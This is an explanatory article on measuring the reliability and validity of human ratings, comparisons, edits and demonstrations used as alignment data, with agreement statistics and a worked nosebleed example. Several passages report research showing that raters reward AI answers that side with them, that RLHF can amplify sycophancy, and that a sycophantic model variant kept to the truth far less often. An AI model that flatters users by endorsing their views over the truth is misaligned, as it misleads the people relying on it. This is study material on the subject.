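# The reliability of human ratings, comparisons, edits and demonstrations as alignment data

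## The four channels and what can go wrong in each

Alignment data are records of human judgment that developers use to train AI systems to behave as people want. Paid annotators supply much of the data, and ordinary users supply some. People can give feedback through four main channels: they can score an output (a rating), choose the best of two or more outputs (a comparison), correct an output (an edit), or produce the right output from scratch (a demonstration). Chatbot developers and researchers who train robots use all four.

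People make mistakes in every channel, share prejudices, and often want different things from the same system. A model trained on their labels learns from all of this, so developers need to know how consistent the labels are and whether they measure what they should.

### One question, four kinds of feedback

Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to stop a nosebleed, and it answers: "Sit down, tilt your head back and pinch the bridge of your nose for ten minutes." The advice sounds sensible but contains two mistakes. The Northern Ireland government's information website, nidirect, tells people to lean forward and pinch the soft part of the nose, just above the nostrils, for at least 10 to 15 minutes. Tilting the head back can let blood run into the airway or the stomach, according to the British Red Cross page *Learn first aid for a child who has a nosebleed*.

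Four annotators do four different jobs. One rates the chatbot's answer 4 out of 5 because it is short and clear. Another compares it with a second answer, "Lean forward and pinch the soft part of your nose for a minute or two", and prefers the second. A third edits the chatbot's answer, changing only "back" to "forward". The fourth writes a new answer without seeing the chatbot's.

The rating is too high. The comparison is correct, but the winning answer still tells the patient to let go far too early. This is normal because, as Lambert notes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the chosen answer is often just better than the alternatives shown, and all of them may be wrong. The edit fixes only one of the two mistakes. The quality of the demonstration, which is written from scratch, depends on how well its writer knows first aid.

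*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) formally describes each channel by the options it gives the annotator. A rater picks a number within a fixed range. In a comparison, the annotator picks one of two outputs, which yields at most one bit of information. An editor can make any change to a given output, and a demonstrator can produce any output at all. The developer therefore learns far more from one demonstration than from one comparison, but the demonstrator has far more room for error. The usual reason for preferring comparisons, which Lambert gives, is that people find it much easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one.

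### Where each channel enters training

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used it to build OpenAI's InstructGPT with 40 contractors. The contractors first wrote demonstrations, and the researchers trained the model to reproduce them (supervised fine-tuning). The contractors then ranked the model's outputs, and the researchers trained a second model, the reward model, to predict which output a contractor would prefer. Finally, the researchers used reinforcement learning to train the first model to write answers that the reward model scored highly, using about 31,000 prompts with no human labels. No person checks the individual answers in that last step, so the first model will also learn the reward model's errors.

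Ratings also feed reward models. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes the direct method, which trains the reward model to predict the 1-to-5 score by minimizing squared error. Developers can also turn ratings into comparisons by pairing the top-rated answer with a lower-rated one. Many comparisons also record how strongly the annotator prefers the winner. Annotators for Meta's Llama 3 marked how much better the winner was on a four-level scale, and Meta's researchers trained only on pairs from the top two levels, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024).

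Edits can serve as demonstrations or comparisons. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes annotators improving the answer they had just chosen, which produced a ranking of edited over chosen over rejected. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways to use edits. A developer can use the edited text as a demonstration, treat it as the winner of a comparison with the original, or count the changes and train the model to reduce that count.

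The half-corrected nosebleed answer still says to pinch the bridge of the nose, so a model that imitates it will repeat the mistake. If the edit is used as a comparison, the model learns only, and correctly, that leaning forward is better than tilting back. If it is used as a cost, the model learns almost nothing, because the editor changed one word and the count of changes doesn't reflect how much that word mattered. Misra and colleagues note that users in general may improve an answer only partly. In their tests with simulated users, combining the different uses worked better than any one alone.

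Editors can also let errors through or ignore the feedback they are meant to follow. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), annotators checking AI-suggested labels made fewer corrections and let more errors through when they had to supply a correction for every label they marked as wrong. That experiment concerned labels, and correcting prose takes more effort. In *HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), editors were supposed to follow written feedback from other annotators, but early on many followed their own opinions. These bad edits shortened the answers by 122 characters on average, while good edits lengthened them by about 33. The researchers suspect this is because deleting is less work than writing.

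### From choices to scores: the Bradley-Terry model

A reward model has to output a number, but a comparison yields only a winner. Most developers bridge the gap with the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the hidden quality scores of the two answers. If the scores are equal, annotators choose A half the time. If A is one point ahead, they choose it 73% of the time, rising to 88% at two points and 95% at three. Training adjusts the scores until the predicted percentages fit the annotators' choices.

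The formula uses only the gap between the two scores. Adding ten points to both changes nothing, so comparisons alone cannot establish whether the better nosebleed answer is any good. The formula also explains every split vote by the size of that gap. If six in ten annotators prefer A, the model puts A 0.4 points ahead, whatever made the other four choose B. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026) state in *BA-DPO* that this assumes every comparison is a noisy but unbiased measurement of the difference in quality, an assumption they say rarely holds.

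### Error, bias and real disagreement

Annotators might split six to four over the two nosebleed answers for several reasons. Some may have misread an answer or clicked the wrong button, which is random error. Most of them may lean towards whichever answer sounds more confident, which is a shared bias. Or they may want different things, in which case rating more carefully would not make them agree.

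*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) separates such causes using a model borrowed from psychology and survey research. The basic model treats a label as the sum of a true value, the item's difficulty, the annotator's consistent tendencies and momentary noise. An extended version allows the true value to differ between annotators. The researchers applied both to 500 pairs of sentences, for which four annotators had judged whether the second sentence followed from the first. When errors were measured against the consensus label, they depended mainly on the item. The odds of an error were about nine times as high for ambiguous items, though some of that effect is circular because the researchers inferred ambiguity partly from the annotations themselves. When they instead counted a label as an error only if the annotator rejected it two months later, the differences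 between items almost disappeared, and differences between annotators became the main source of variation. Four people are too few to estimate precisely how much annotators vary, but a good part of the apparent error came from annotators who stood by their own reading of the sentences.

Averaging ratings reduces only random error. Suppose the flawed nosebleed answer deserves a 2, every annotator adds 1.5 points for its confident tone, and individual ratings vary randomly by about a point. A single rating will be about 3.5, give or take 1, and the average of a hundred will be about 3.5, give or take 0.1. The extra ratings make the result more precise but leave it 1.5 points too high. One annotator's harshness averages out if many annotators share the work, but not if that annotator labels everything. Even errors from tiredness may not be random. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026)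 raises the possibility that changes in an annotator's state during the work push labels in a consistent direction.

Shared bias is hard to remove because it can't be detected from the votes alone. Ferrara and colleagues give each annotator a bias term, the number of points added to an answer for a feature such as great length. They prove that the votes determine how biased annotators are relative to one another, but not their average bias. If everyone adds a point for length, the votes look exactly as they would if length really made answers a point better. Someone therefore has to decide, without relying on the votes, how much length should count, which the researchers call a normative decision. They also simulated sixty annotators who favoured answers signed with certain names and, without correcting for this bias, trained a model on the votes with direct preference optimization, a common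 method that skips the separate reward model. The model was balanced before training, but afterwards it signed with a favoured kind of name 96% of the time.

Human raters can be biased towards answers that flatter them. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants in two studies rated the answers of an AI that sided with them about 9% higher in quality. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) uses an idealised mathematical model to examine how such a bias affects training. In this model, training makes an AI more sycophantic if annotators on balance favour answers that endorse the user's stance over true ones. The paper conjectures that the effect is worse when the same person writes the prompt and labels the answers.

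Real disagreement calls for different treatment. One reader with a nosebleed wants two lines of instructions, while another also wants to know when to see a doctor. A majority vote discards one reader's preference, and an average of their scores represents an answer that neither would choose. Zhang and colleagues found that annotators disagreed about which answer was better in 39% of pairs in one preference dataset and 24% in another. They judged that factors such as length, complexity or an unclear prompt had influenced more than 75% of these disagreements. In one pair, the prompt asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift, and the answers were 356 and 53 words long.

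That 75% is less reliable than it looks, because the researchers assigned the causes themselves after reading the examples, and one disagreement could have several causes, including a factual error that only some annotators had noticed. Wang and colleagues, three of whom also worked on *Diverging Preferences*, took nearly the opposite approach to disagreement in their own dataset. They found that outlying judgments tended to be mistaken, so they kept only the feedback of the three annotators who agreed most. Each approach suits some disagreements. Annotators who disagree about how long an answer should be just have different preferences. But a lone dissenter on whether to tilt the head back may be wrong, or may be the only one who has taken a first aid course.

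Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, object that most major public preference datasets hold only one annotator's label or a single merged one, so users of the data cannot choose between these policies afterwards. They recommend publishing every annotator's label, which takes little extra effort.

### Reliability and validity

Reliability is the degree to which repeating a measurement, with the same annotator or another, gives the same result. Classical test theory, the branch of psychology that deals with test scores, defines it as a share of variance:

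reliability = variance of true scores / variance of observed scores

If the true scores of a set of answers have a variance of 3 and random error adds 1, reliability is 3/4. In this theory, a true score is the average that endless repetition would produce, so it includes any bias that every annotator shares and can be wrong.

Validity is the degree to which a label measures what it is meant to measure, such as the accuracy of an answer or a person's settled preference. It depends on the purpose. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave the same model different instructions and had about 400 people talk to one version each, either about policy questions or about emails they were writing. The version with orders to put accuracy first kept to the truth far better when a simulated user pushed back: 82% accuracy on a standard test, against 60% for the model with no special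 instructions and 9% for the most sycophantic version. Participants nonetheless found it less respectful and less satisfying than any other version. Their ratings may be perfectly valid as a measure of satisfaction. As a measure of accuracy they point the wrong way. (The accuracy figures come from the separate test, and not from the conversations that people rated.)

The nosebleed example shows that annotators can mostly agree and still be wrong. Dunne, Abouabdallah and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring knowledge of first aid in epistaxis*, asked 129 members of the British public how they would stop a nosebleed, and 83% had the technique wrong. Suppose that everyone with the wrong technique would approve the chatbot's answer and everyone else would reject it. A single annotator would then approve the bad answer 83% of the time, and a majority vote of five would approve it 96% of the time.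 Adding annotators makes the result worse because a majority vote amplifies the most common belief, which in this case is mistaken.

In the same survey, 64% of the 116 emergency department staff also had the technique wrong. On the same assumption, a panel of five such staff would approve the bad answer about 75% of the time. The assumption is harsh, because people can be wrong in different ways, some would recognise good advice on seeing it, and a careful annotator would look the matter up. The standard of correctness is also open to question, since Dunne and colleagues point out that the official advice rests on expert opinion and anatomical good sense because controlled trials are lacking. But agreement coefficients would not reveal the error in such a panel, because they compare annotators only with one another.

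## How agreement and reliability are calculated

The simplest measure of reliability is percent agreement, the share of items to which two annotators give the same label. It is easy to interpret, but chance agreement inflates it. Two people who each approve 90% of answers at random, without reading any, will agree 82% of the time. Most other measures subtract an estimate of this chance agreement.

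### Cohen's kappa

Cohen's kappa makes the correction for two annotators who label the same items:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the rate at which two raters would agree if each assigned labels at random but used each label as often as they actually did.

Suppose two raters label 100 chatbot answers "good" or "bad". Both say "good" on 85 and both say "bad" on 5. They disagree on the other 10, and each rater is the harsher one on five of those. Each has then called 90 answers good and 10 bad, so chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and

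kappa = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

The raters agree on 90% of the 100 answers, but kappa is low because they disagree about which ones are bad. Each rejected ten answers, only five of which the other also rejected. If they had agreed on 45 good and 45 bad answers, and each had rejected a different five of the remaining ten, agreement would still be 90%, but kappa would be 0.80.

Rare labels often produce this gap. For *BAIT* (2026), two annotators searched 50 news articles for wording that might trigger cognitive biases. One marked the bandwagon effect in three articles and the other in four. They agreed on 45 of the 50, but kappa was only 0.23, and the counts imply that they marked only one article in common. In a more extreme case from *PairPref* (2026), one annotator accepted all 200 pairs of test materials and the other accepted 199. Kappa was exactly 0, because an annotator who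 accepts everything cannot agree with anyone more often than chance. There was almost nothing to reject, so the zero is not evidence of careless work, and the test could not show whether the annotators would have recognised a bad pair.

Other coefficients estimate chance agreement differently, as James (2026) explains in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement measures. Bennett's S assumes that every label is equally likely by chance, and Gwet's AC1 uses an estimate that is more stable when one label dominates. For the 100 chatbot answers, kappa is 0.44, S is 0.80 and AC1 is 0.88. Readers cannot tell from a coefficient alone which of these situations produced it, so researchers should also publish the counts.

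Kappa also falls when annotators use different thresholds for applying a label. One *BAIT* annotator found negativity bias in 24 articles and the other in 11. Even if all 11 were among the 24, the two would disagree on 13 articles and kappa could not exceed 0.47. Defining the threshold more clearly would help here more than reading the articles more closely.

Researchers often describe kappas as "fair", "moderate" or "substantial", but James notes that the cut-offs for these labels are not universally accepted. Small samples make the labels even less dependable. With 100 items, the 95% confidence interval around the kappa of 0.44 runs from roughly 0.15 to 0.75.

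### Scales and larger groups of raters

Plain kappa counts a 4 against a 5 as the same disagreement as a 1 against a 5. Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses. With quadratic weights, the usual choice, the penalty is the square of the distance, so a four-point gap is penalized 16 times as much as a one-point gap. In *BLUEPRINT Rebuilding a Legacy* (2026), raters graded the relevance of search results as 0, 1 or 2. One pair of raters agreed on 72.8% of items, with a plain kappa of 0.36 and a quadratic-weighted kappa of 0.52. Two other pairings had raw agreement close to each other, at 76.7% and 77.2%, but their plain kappas were 0.51 and 0.36. The kappas differ because of chance agreement, which works out at about 52% for the first of these pairings and 64% for the second.

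Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of raters and with missing ratings, which makes it useful for large projects where each annotator labels only part of the data:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

The researcher chooses how to measure disagreement. For categories, two labels either match or do not, and for scores the squared difference is a common choice. For two raters with complete categorical data, alpha is approximately equal to Cohen's kappa. James calls them equivalent, but alpha pools both raters' labels to estimate chance agreement. For the 100 chatbot answers, alpha is 0.447 and kappa is 0.444, and the difference grows when one rater is harsher than the other.

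The intraclass correlation (ICC) treats ratings as numbers and estimates how much of their variance comes from real differences between the items. It has several versions, which can give different values for the same ratings. Suppose one rater gives four answers 2, 3, 4 and 5, and a harsher rater gives them 1, 2, 3 and 4. A consistency ICC ignores the constant gap and equals 1, while an absolute-agreement ICC counts the gap as error and equals 0.77. The gap matters if different people rate different answers and the developer trains a reward model on the raw scores, but not if the developer only uses each person's scores to rank the answers that person rated.

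An ICC also depends on which items the raters see. The batch in the earlier example had a true variance of 3 and an error variance of 1, so its reliability was 0.75. If the same raters scored a batch of more similar answers just as carefully, the error variance would still be 1, but a true variance of 0.5 would lower the reliability to 0.33.

### Repeating the measurement

Test-retest consistency compares the labels an annotator gives the same items at different times. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) cites a count that found only 56 of more than 80,000 papers in a large archive of language research reported it. One researcher interviewed for the study doubted that anyone had ever done it. Repeat labels are useful because they help to separate carelessness from real differences of opinion. An annotator who disagrees with others but labels the same items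 consistently over time probably holds a settled view.

*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) reports how consistently annotators agreed with themselves and with each other. Annotators rated pairs of AI responses on five-point scales, and later rated some pairs again with the two responses in reverse order. Every repeat rating was within one point of the original. Different annotators agreed less well, with an average rank correlation of 0.445 for ratings of meaning. This suggests stable differences between people, although "within one point" is a lenient standard on a five-point scale.

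Harvey and colleagues report that there is no agreed practice for how long to wait before asking annotators to repeat a judgment. Annotators may remember their first answer if the delay is too short, and their opinions may really have changed if it is too long. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated comparisons after three days and favoured the same response in 68% of 75 cases.

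Split-half reliability requires only one annotation session. Researchers randomly divide the annotations for each question into two halves, calculate a full set of scores from each half and correlate the two sets. *Word Affect Intensities* (Mohammad, 2017) used this method to check scores for how strongly words convey emotions such as anger, averaging the correlation over 100 random splits. The result slightly understates the reliability of the final scores, because those use all the annotations.

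### What agreement implies about accuracy

Suppose every item has one right label out of two, and each of two raters finds it with probability p, independently of the other. They agree if both are right or both are wrong, so

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

Solving for p gives

p = (1 + √(2 × agreement − 1)) / 2

An agreement rate of 73% then implies that each rater is right about 84% of the time, and 63% implies about 75.5%. The raters are more accurate than the agreement rate suggests because one person's mistake is enough to cause a disagreement. (An accuracy of 16% would also produce 73% agreement, so the formula needs the further assumption that raters do better than chance.)

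The same algebra works for one person on two occasions if a settled preference replaces the right label. The 68% repeat rate above would then mean that participants reported their settled preference about 80% of the time. This estimate ignores their option to call the responses about the same, and any memory of their first answer.

The agreement rate between two raters does not by itself show which is more accurate. Platanios, Blum and Mitchell, in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, prove that if three raters make independent errors, their agreement rates are enough to calculate each rater's accuracy without knowing any correct answers. For example, if raters A and B agree on 80% of items, A and C on 74%, and B and C on 68%, then A is right about 95% of the time, B 84% and C 77%.

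Everything here rests on independence. Platanios and colleagues also give the general formula for two raters:

agreement = 1 − e₁ − e₂ + 2e₁₂

The two raters' error rates are e₁ and e₂, and e₁₂ is the share of items that both get wrong. If their errors are independent, e₁₂ equals e₁ × e₂. Without that assumption, e₁₂ is unknown, and the same votes are consistent with a wide range of accuracies. When the raters disagree on a two-option item, exactly one of them is wrong, so if they agree on 73% of items, their average accuracy is between 13.5% and 86.5%.

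Shared bias raises e₁₂. Suppose two raters choose the longer answer 90% of the time, regardless of its content, and the longer answer is really better in 70% of pairs. They agree 82% of the time, so the formula gives an accuracy of 90%, which is actually the rate at which they choose the longer answer. Their true accuracy is 66%. *JABER* (2026) lists response length, presentation order and a common interface among the possible causes of such correlated judgments, and warns that methods that assume independence may treat the resulting agreement as strong evidence of correctness.

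Even unbiased raters break the independence assumption if some items are harder than others. Suppose all raters get the easy half of the comparisons right and guess on the other half. Accuracy and agreement are both 75%, but the formula estimates accuracy at 85%. A similar problem arises if raters recognise good answers more easily than bad ones. *Streaming algorithms for evaluating noisy judges on unlabeled data* (2023) shows that errors can be independent among the truly good items and among the truly bad ones without being independent overall. Real batches nearly always mix easy and hard items, so this formula usually overestimates accuracy.

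A second method from Platanios and colleagues handles dependent errors by choosing the solution that fits the votes with as little dependence as possible. In their tests on software classifiers, the estimates came within a few percentage points of the truth. But if human annotators share a strong bias, the least dependent solution would be wrong.

Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, analyses a case in which high reliability was misleading. Three experts and five crowdworkers had rated the same 1,600 news summaries. For coherence, the reliability of the average score was 0.79 for the experts and 0.83 for the crowdworkers. If both groups had been measuring the same quality, their averages should have correlated at about 0.81, but the correlation was 0.04. The crowdworkers' scores varied with the news article but hardly at all with the system that had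 written the summary, even though the ratings were meant to compare systems. This doesn't prove that the experts were right. The two groups also worked under different conditions, since the experts could see each other's first scores before rating again, and the study does not identify what caused the split.

### Averaging over raters

The Spearman-Brown formula predicts how much averaging improves reliability. If a single rating has reliability R, the average of k ratings has reliability

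R(k) = kR / (1 + (k − 1)R)

Reliability is the share of the variance in ratings that comes from the true scores. Averaging k independent ratings raises reliability because it divides the error variance by k and leaves the variance of the true scores unchanged. If a single rating has a reliability of 0.3, a developer needs ten raters per item to reach 0.8.

In *k-Rater Reliability*, Wong and Paritosh (2022) checked the formula on 353 word pairs that 13 people had scored for similarity. A single rating had a reliability of 0.590, and the average of 13 had 0.950. They then collected two new sets of 13 ratings per pair, and the averages from the two sets agreed with a reliability of 0.940. With only two ratings per pair, the formula predicted well how reliability rises as more ratings are averaged. They recommend reporting both figures, because the single-rating figure describes the labelling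 process and the average's figure describes the data that people use. They know of no equivalent formula for majority votes.

Labels that are unreliable for single items can also support firm conclusions about the items as a whole. *TIMELINE-BENCH* (Gupta, Arora and Tankala, 2026) gave 16 AI agents 56 video-editing assignments. Professional video editors compared each agent's video with a reference version, with three editors judging each of the 863 pairs. Krippendorff's alpha for single judgments was only 0.103, partly because the editors preferred the reference version 83.5% of the time, so two judgments drawn at random would match about 71% of the time anyway.

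The researchers mainly wanted to know how often each agent's videos won or tied, averaged over the assignments. To test the reliability of these rates, they randomly drew one of the three judgments for each pair of videos and calculated a rate for every agent, then did the same with the other two judgments. Over 3,000 draws, the two sets of 16 rates had an average correlation of 0.70. From this they calculated a reliability of 0.632 for rates based on one judgment per pair and, using the Spearman-Brown formula, 0.838 for rates based on three.

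The formula is applied here to 0.632, not to the alpha of 0.103. Applied to 0.103, it gives only about 0.26, so three judgments of one video would make a poor label. The rates are more reliable because each one pools judgments of dozens of videos. They can be used to rank the agents reasonably well, but they don't show whether a particular video was better than the reference, and a developer who trained on the individual verdicts would need a great many of them. The 0.838 accounts only for noise in the judgments. Different assignments might change the ranking, and averaging would not remove any taste that all the professionals share.

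### When disagreement carries information

In best-worst scaling, annotators see a small set of items, usually four, and pick the best and the worst. If they pick A as best and D as worst, those two choices give the order of five of the six pairs, all except B and C. An item's score is the share of times annotators picked it as best minus the share of times they picked it as worst.

Mohammad argues that ordinary agreement measures don't suit this method. If two words express almost equal anger, annotators should disagree about which expresses more, and their disagreement gives the words similar scores. If they all chose the same word, the scores would exaggerate a tiny difference. Mohammad therefore measured whether the final scores were repeatable and found split-half correlations above 0.9.

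The Bradley-Terry model treats comparisons in the same way. Under it, two annotators agree on only 61% of pairs in which one answer is one point better than the other, and on 91% of pairs with a three-point gap. A low agreement rate may therefore mean only that the developer chose closely matched pairs. But a split vote is evidence about quality only if the annotators disagreed because the answers were nearly equal, not because they were careless or wanted different things.

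### Edits and demonstrations

A rating scale offers only a few labels, but there are many good ways to explain how to stop a nosebleed. One writer might put "Lean forward and pinch the soft part of your nose", and another "Squeeze your nostrils shut with your chin towards your chest". Both are fine, though they share almost no wording. Changing "forward" to "back" in the first version makes it wrong but leaves the text nearly identical. A measure of word overlap would therefore show low agreement between the two good answers and high agreement between the first answer and its incorrect copy.

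Krippendorff's alpha can in principle handle free text if the researcher supplies a measure of the distance between two texts. *Measuring Annotator Agreement Generally across Complex Structured, Multi-object, and Free-text Annotation Tasks* (Braylan, Alonso and Lease, 2022) tried this on seven kinds of complex label, including translations, and found that choosing the distance measure was a key obstacle and that the resulting alphas were hard to interpret. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) also needs a similarity measure to compare annotators' texts. Any such agreement figure depends partly on the measure, and Harvey and colleagues caution that agreement is not necessarily meaningful when annotators produce new material.

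Researchers can avoid the problem by asking narrower questions, such as whether two editors changed the same passages, or what a second editor would still change in an edited text. They can also have other people rate demonstrations, but the reliability of those ratings limits what they can learn.

| Channel | Suitable measures | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | ICC; alpha with distances; weighted kappa for two raters; test-retest consistency | Some raters are harsher than others |
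| Comparison | Percent agreement with kappa or alpha; test-retest with the order reversed; split-half reliability of the final scores | Agreement falls when the outputs are close in quality |
| Edit | Overlap between the changed passages; a second editor's further changes | Different corrections can be equally good |
| Demonstration | Ratings or comparisons of the finished work | Good examples need not resemble one another |

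### Comparing figures from different channels

Even for ratings and comparisons, the figures can't be compared directly. Suppose annotators' impressions of each answer equal its true quality plus random error, and quality and error have equal variance. If they report their impressions as scores, the ICC is 0.50. If they use the same impressions to choose between two random answers, two annotators agree 67% of the time (assuming normal distributions), and kappa is 0.33. A reader who saw these three figures in different papers might easily conclude that one channel was better than another, even though the annotators and their judgment are the same.

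Studies also use different items, numbers of options and rules for ties, and some report single judgments while others report averages. A fair comparison needs the same people to judge the same items through both channels, with the results expressed in a common unit. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) converts each annotator's ratings or choices into a ranking and correlates that ranking with the group's. This puts the channels on one scale, but they may still require different amounts of work. Ranking 20 items takes 20 ratings, or 190 comparisons if annotators judge every pair, so a channel can look more reliable just because people spent more time on it.

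## Ratings: how people use scales, and how stable their scores are

To rate a chatbot's answer, an annotator reads it, forms an impression of its quality and turns that impression into a number. Memories of earlier scores can affect that number. Each step can introduce errors, and asking more people removes only some of them.

### From impression to score

An annotator's impression of one quality can affect the scores they give for others, which psychologists call a halo effect. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) collected scores from 0 to 4 for the helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity of about 21,000 chatbot answers. Helpfulness and correctness scores had a correlation of 0.94. The researchers suggest that nearly all the answers were coherent, so accuracy largely determined how helpful they were.

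But a correlation of 0.94 between helpfulness and correctness is slightly too high for two separate judgments. In the final data, agreement between two annotators was about 0.79 for each quality. Treating that as a reliability, the Spearman-Brown formula gives about 0.92 for the average of three annotators. If errors in the two scores were independent, the correlation would be at most about 0.92, even if helpfulness and correctness were the same thing. Errors in one score therefore probably carried over to the other. Some of this may not be a halo effect, since an annotator who wrongly believes a fact is false will sensibly lower both scores. The carryover was also limited, since helpfulness and verbosity had a correlation of only 0.06.

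*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, in which people rated how similar two AI responses were, included a small direct test of whether similar form affects judgments of meaning. The researchers took three pairs of responses with different content and gave both responses in each pair the same kinds of formatting and stock phrases. Eight annotators gave these pairs average scores of 3.6 to 4.1 out of 5 for similarity of form, compared with 2.7 for ordinary pairs with different content. The altered pairs scored slightly lower than the ordinary pairs for similarity of meaning, so the matching format did not make their meanings seem more alike.

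People with the same impression can also give different scores. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026) asked eight people to rate clips of simulated robots and let them choose how many rating levels to use. They chose between 4 and 12 levels, and some used a level only once. The researchers trained separate reward models for each person and relied on the order of the levels, so they didn't have to decide whether one person's 6 meant the same as another's 3. Some annotators will be more lenient than others, so a developer who pools raw scores from many annotators does have to decide how those scores compare.

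Researchers can try to set the meaning of a scale with examples. Li, Mire and colleagues (2026), in *PluriHarms*, had 100 people score how harmful it would be for an AI to answer each of 150 prompts. A question about the weather in Seattle marked 0, and a request for help with child trafficking marked 100. Participants scored the prompts between these two points according to their own values. People with more experience of online abuse still tended to give higher scores, and more educated participants gave lower ones. Such traits explained only about 2% of the variation in scores, while features of the prompts explained 27%.

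Scores often cluster at one end of a scale. The average coherence score in HelpSteer2 was 3.64 out of 4, which left annotators little room to distinguish good answers from very good ones. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) found in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* that participants' scores for specific qualities of an answer bunched towards 100. This is partly to be expected, because participants were scoring the answer they had liked best.

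Kharyal and colleagues point out that people adjust their internal standards over time, so a robot's clumsy walk might earn a good score early in training and a poor one later. Kirk and colleagues used a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect" and hid the number, so that participants would not anchor on it in later conversations. Wang and colleagues instead had annotators rate two answers to the same prompt in a row, so that they would remember the first score and the gap between the two would reflect the difference in quality. Li and colleagues shuffled the prompts for each participant, which stops drift in standards from favouring particular prompts but leaves it in the data as noise.

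A person's ranking of items may be more stable than the scores they assign. In *From Citations to Contributions* (2026), annotators scored how much each section of 50 research papers contributed, and did this twice. Their rankings of the sections stayed highly stable, while the weights they assigned varied more. Different people may still disagree about the order. *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026) reports ICCs of 0.49 to 0.55 for single ratings of AI-written interpretations. It uses a version of the ICC that ignores constant differences in harshness between raters, so those differences can't explain the modest figures.

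### Agreement before and after quality control

Wang and colleagues raised agreement sharply while they were building HelpSteer2. Three of about 1,000 annotators scored each answer, and two more joined them if the first three differed by more than 2 points on helpfulness. The researchers measured agreement with quadratic-weighted kappa at three stages:

| Stage | Helpfulness | Correctness | Coherence | Complexity | Verbosity |
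|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial collection | 0.465 | 0.472 | 0.169 | 0.293 | 0.342 |
| After improvements | 0.706 | 0.715 | 0.387 | 0.416 | 0.536 |
| After final filter | 0.791 | 0.793 | 0.428 | 0.427 | 0.548 |

The first row describes the early annotations. Before the second measurement, the researchers and their contractor clarified the instructions, reviewed every annotation at least twice and removed annotators who consistently disagreed with others. They also kept only the three scores for each answer that agreed most closely. For the last row, they dropped about 10% of the samples because annotators still differed by more than 2 points on helpfulness. In total, they excluded about half of all annotations from the dataset.

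Keeping the three scores that agree best raises measured agreement even if nobody rates more carefully. Suppose five annotators toss coins to label each answer good or bad. At least three of the five labels will always match, so keeping those three produces a kappa of 1 from random labels. The effect is weaker on a five-point scale, and HelpSteer2's average of 3.41 annotators per answer implies that only about a fifth of the answers went to five people. But those answers had the largest disagreements, which quadratic weights penalize most.

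The figures for verbosity suggest that part of the improvement was real. The final filter used only helpfulness scores, and it raised kappa by 0.085 for helpfulness but by 0.012 for verbosity. Kappa for verbosity had risen by 0.194 at the previous stage. If the choice of the best three scores also depended on helpfulness, most of that rise probably came from clearer instructions and the removal of unreliable annotators.

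A reward model based on Llama 3 70B scored 88.8% on a standard test of picking the better answer when trained on HelpSteer2, and 66.1% when trained on its predecessor, which had one annotator per answer. The datasets also differ in their prompts and answers, so better labels may explain only part of the gain.

### Do ratings record preferences?

Annotators can agree on a score even if they had no opinion before being asked. Drawing on survey research, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many ratings do not reflect genuine preferences, and that developers should check for this before deciding how to combine the ratings. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that, on several issues, people's answers to the same political questions at different times were only weakly correlated, as if many had no settled view. Later experiments found that people often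 construct a preference on the spot, and choose differently when the same outcome is described as a "10% mortality rate" instead of a "90% survival rate".

Ghafouri and colleagues sort ratings into four types, which they think call for different treatment:

| Type | What the annotator does | Example from PRISM | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | Gives a score without having a preference | Scores of 10, 50 and 100 for the same reply to "Hello" | Exclude it or give it less weight |
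| Constructed preference | Forms a view from whatever stands out at the time | Scores of 87 and 54 for a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
| Measurement artifact | Misreads the answer or the task | Scores of 47 and 1 for an answer that only repeated the prompt | Fix the task or screen annotators |
| Genuine preference | Reports a real view, which may not be fully settled | Scores of 63 and 85 for an answer agreeing with a political statement | Use it for training |

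Annotators may also interpret a question differently. One may take "helpful" to mean informative, and another emotionally supportive. Asking each annotator again will not reveal the difference, because each can apply their own meaning consistently.

To find out how common inconsistency is, the researchers searched PRISM and PluriHarms for similar prompts that the same person had rated. Software turned each prompt into a list of numbers and measured how closely two lists matched, with 1 as the highest similarity. The researchers required a similarity of 0.9 in PRISM, where some material appeared more than once, and 0.7 in PluriHarms, where nobody rated the same prompt twice. They called two ratings inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points on the 100-point scale, roughly one standard deviation of the shifts in a person's ratings.

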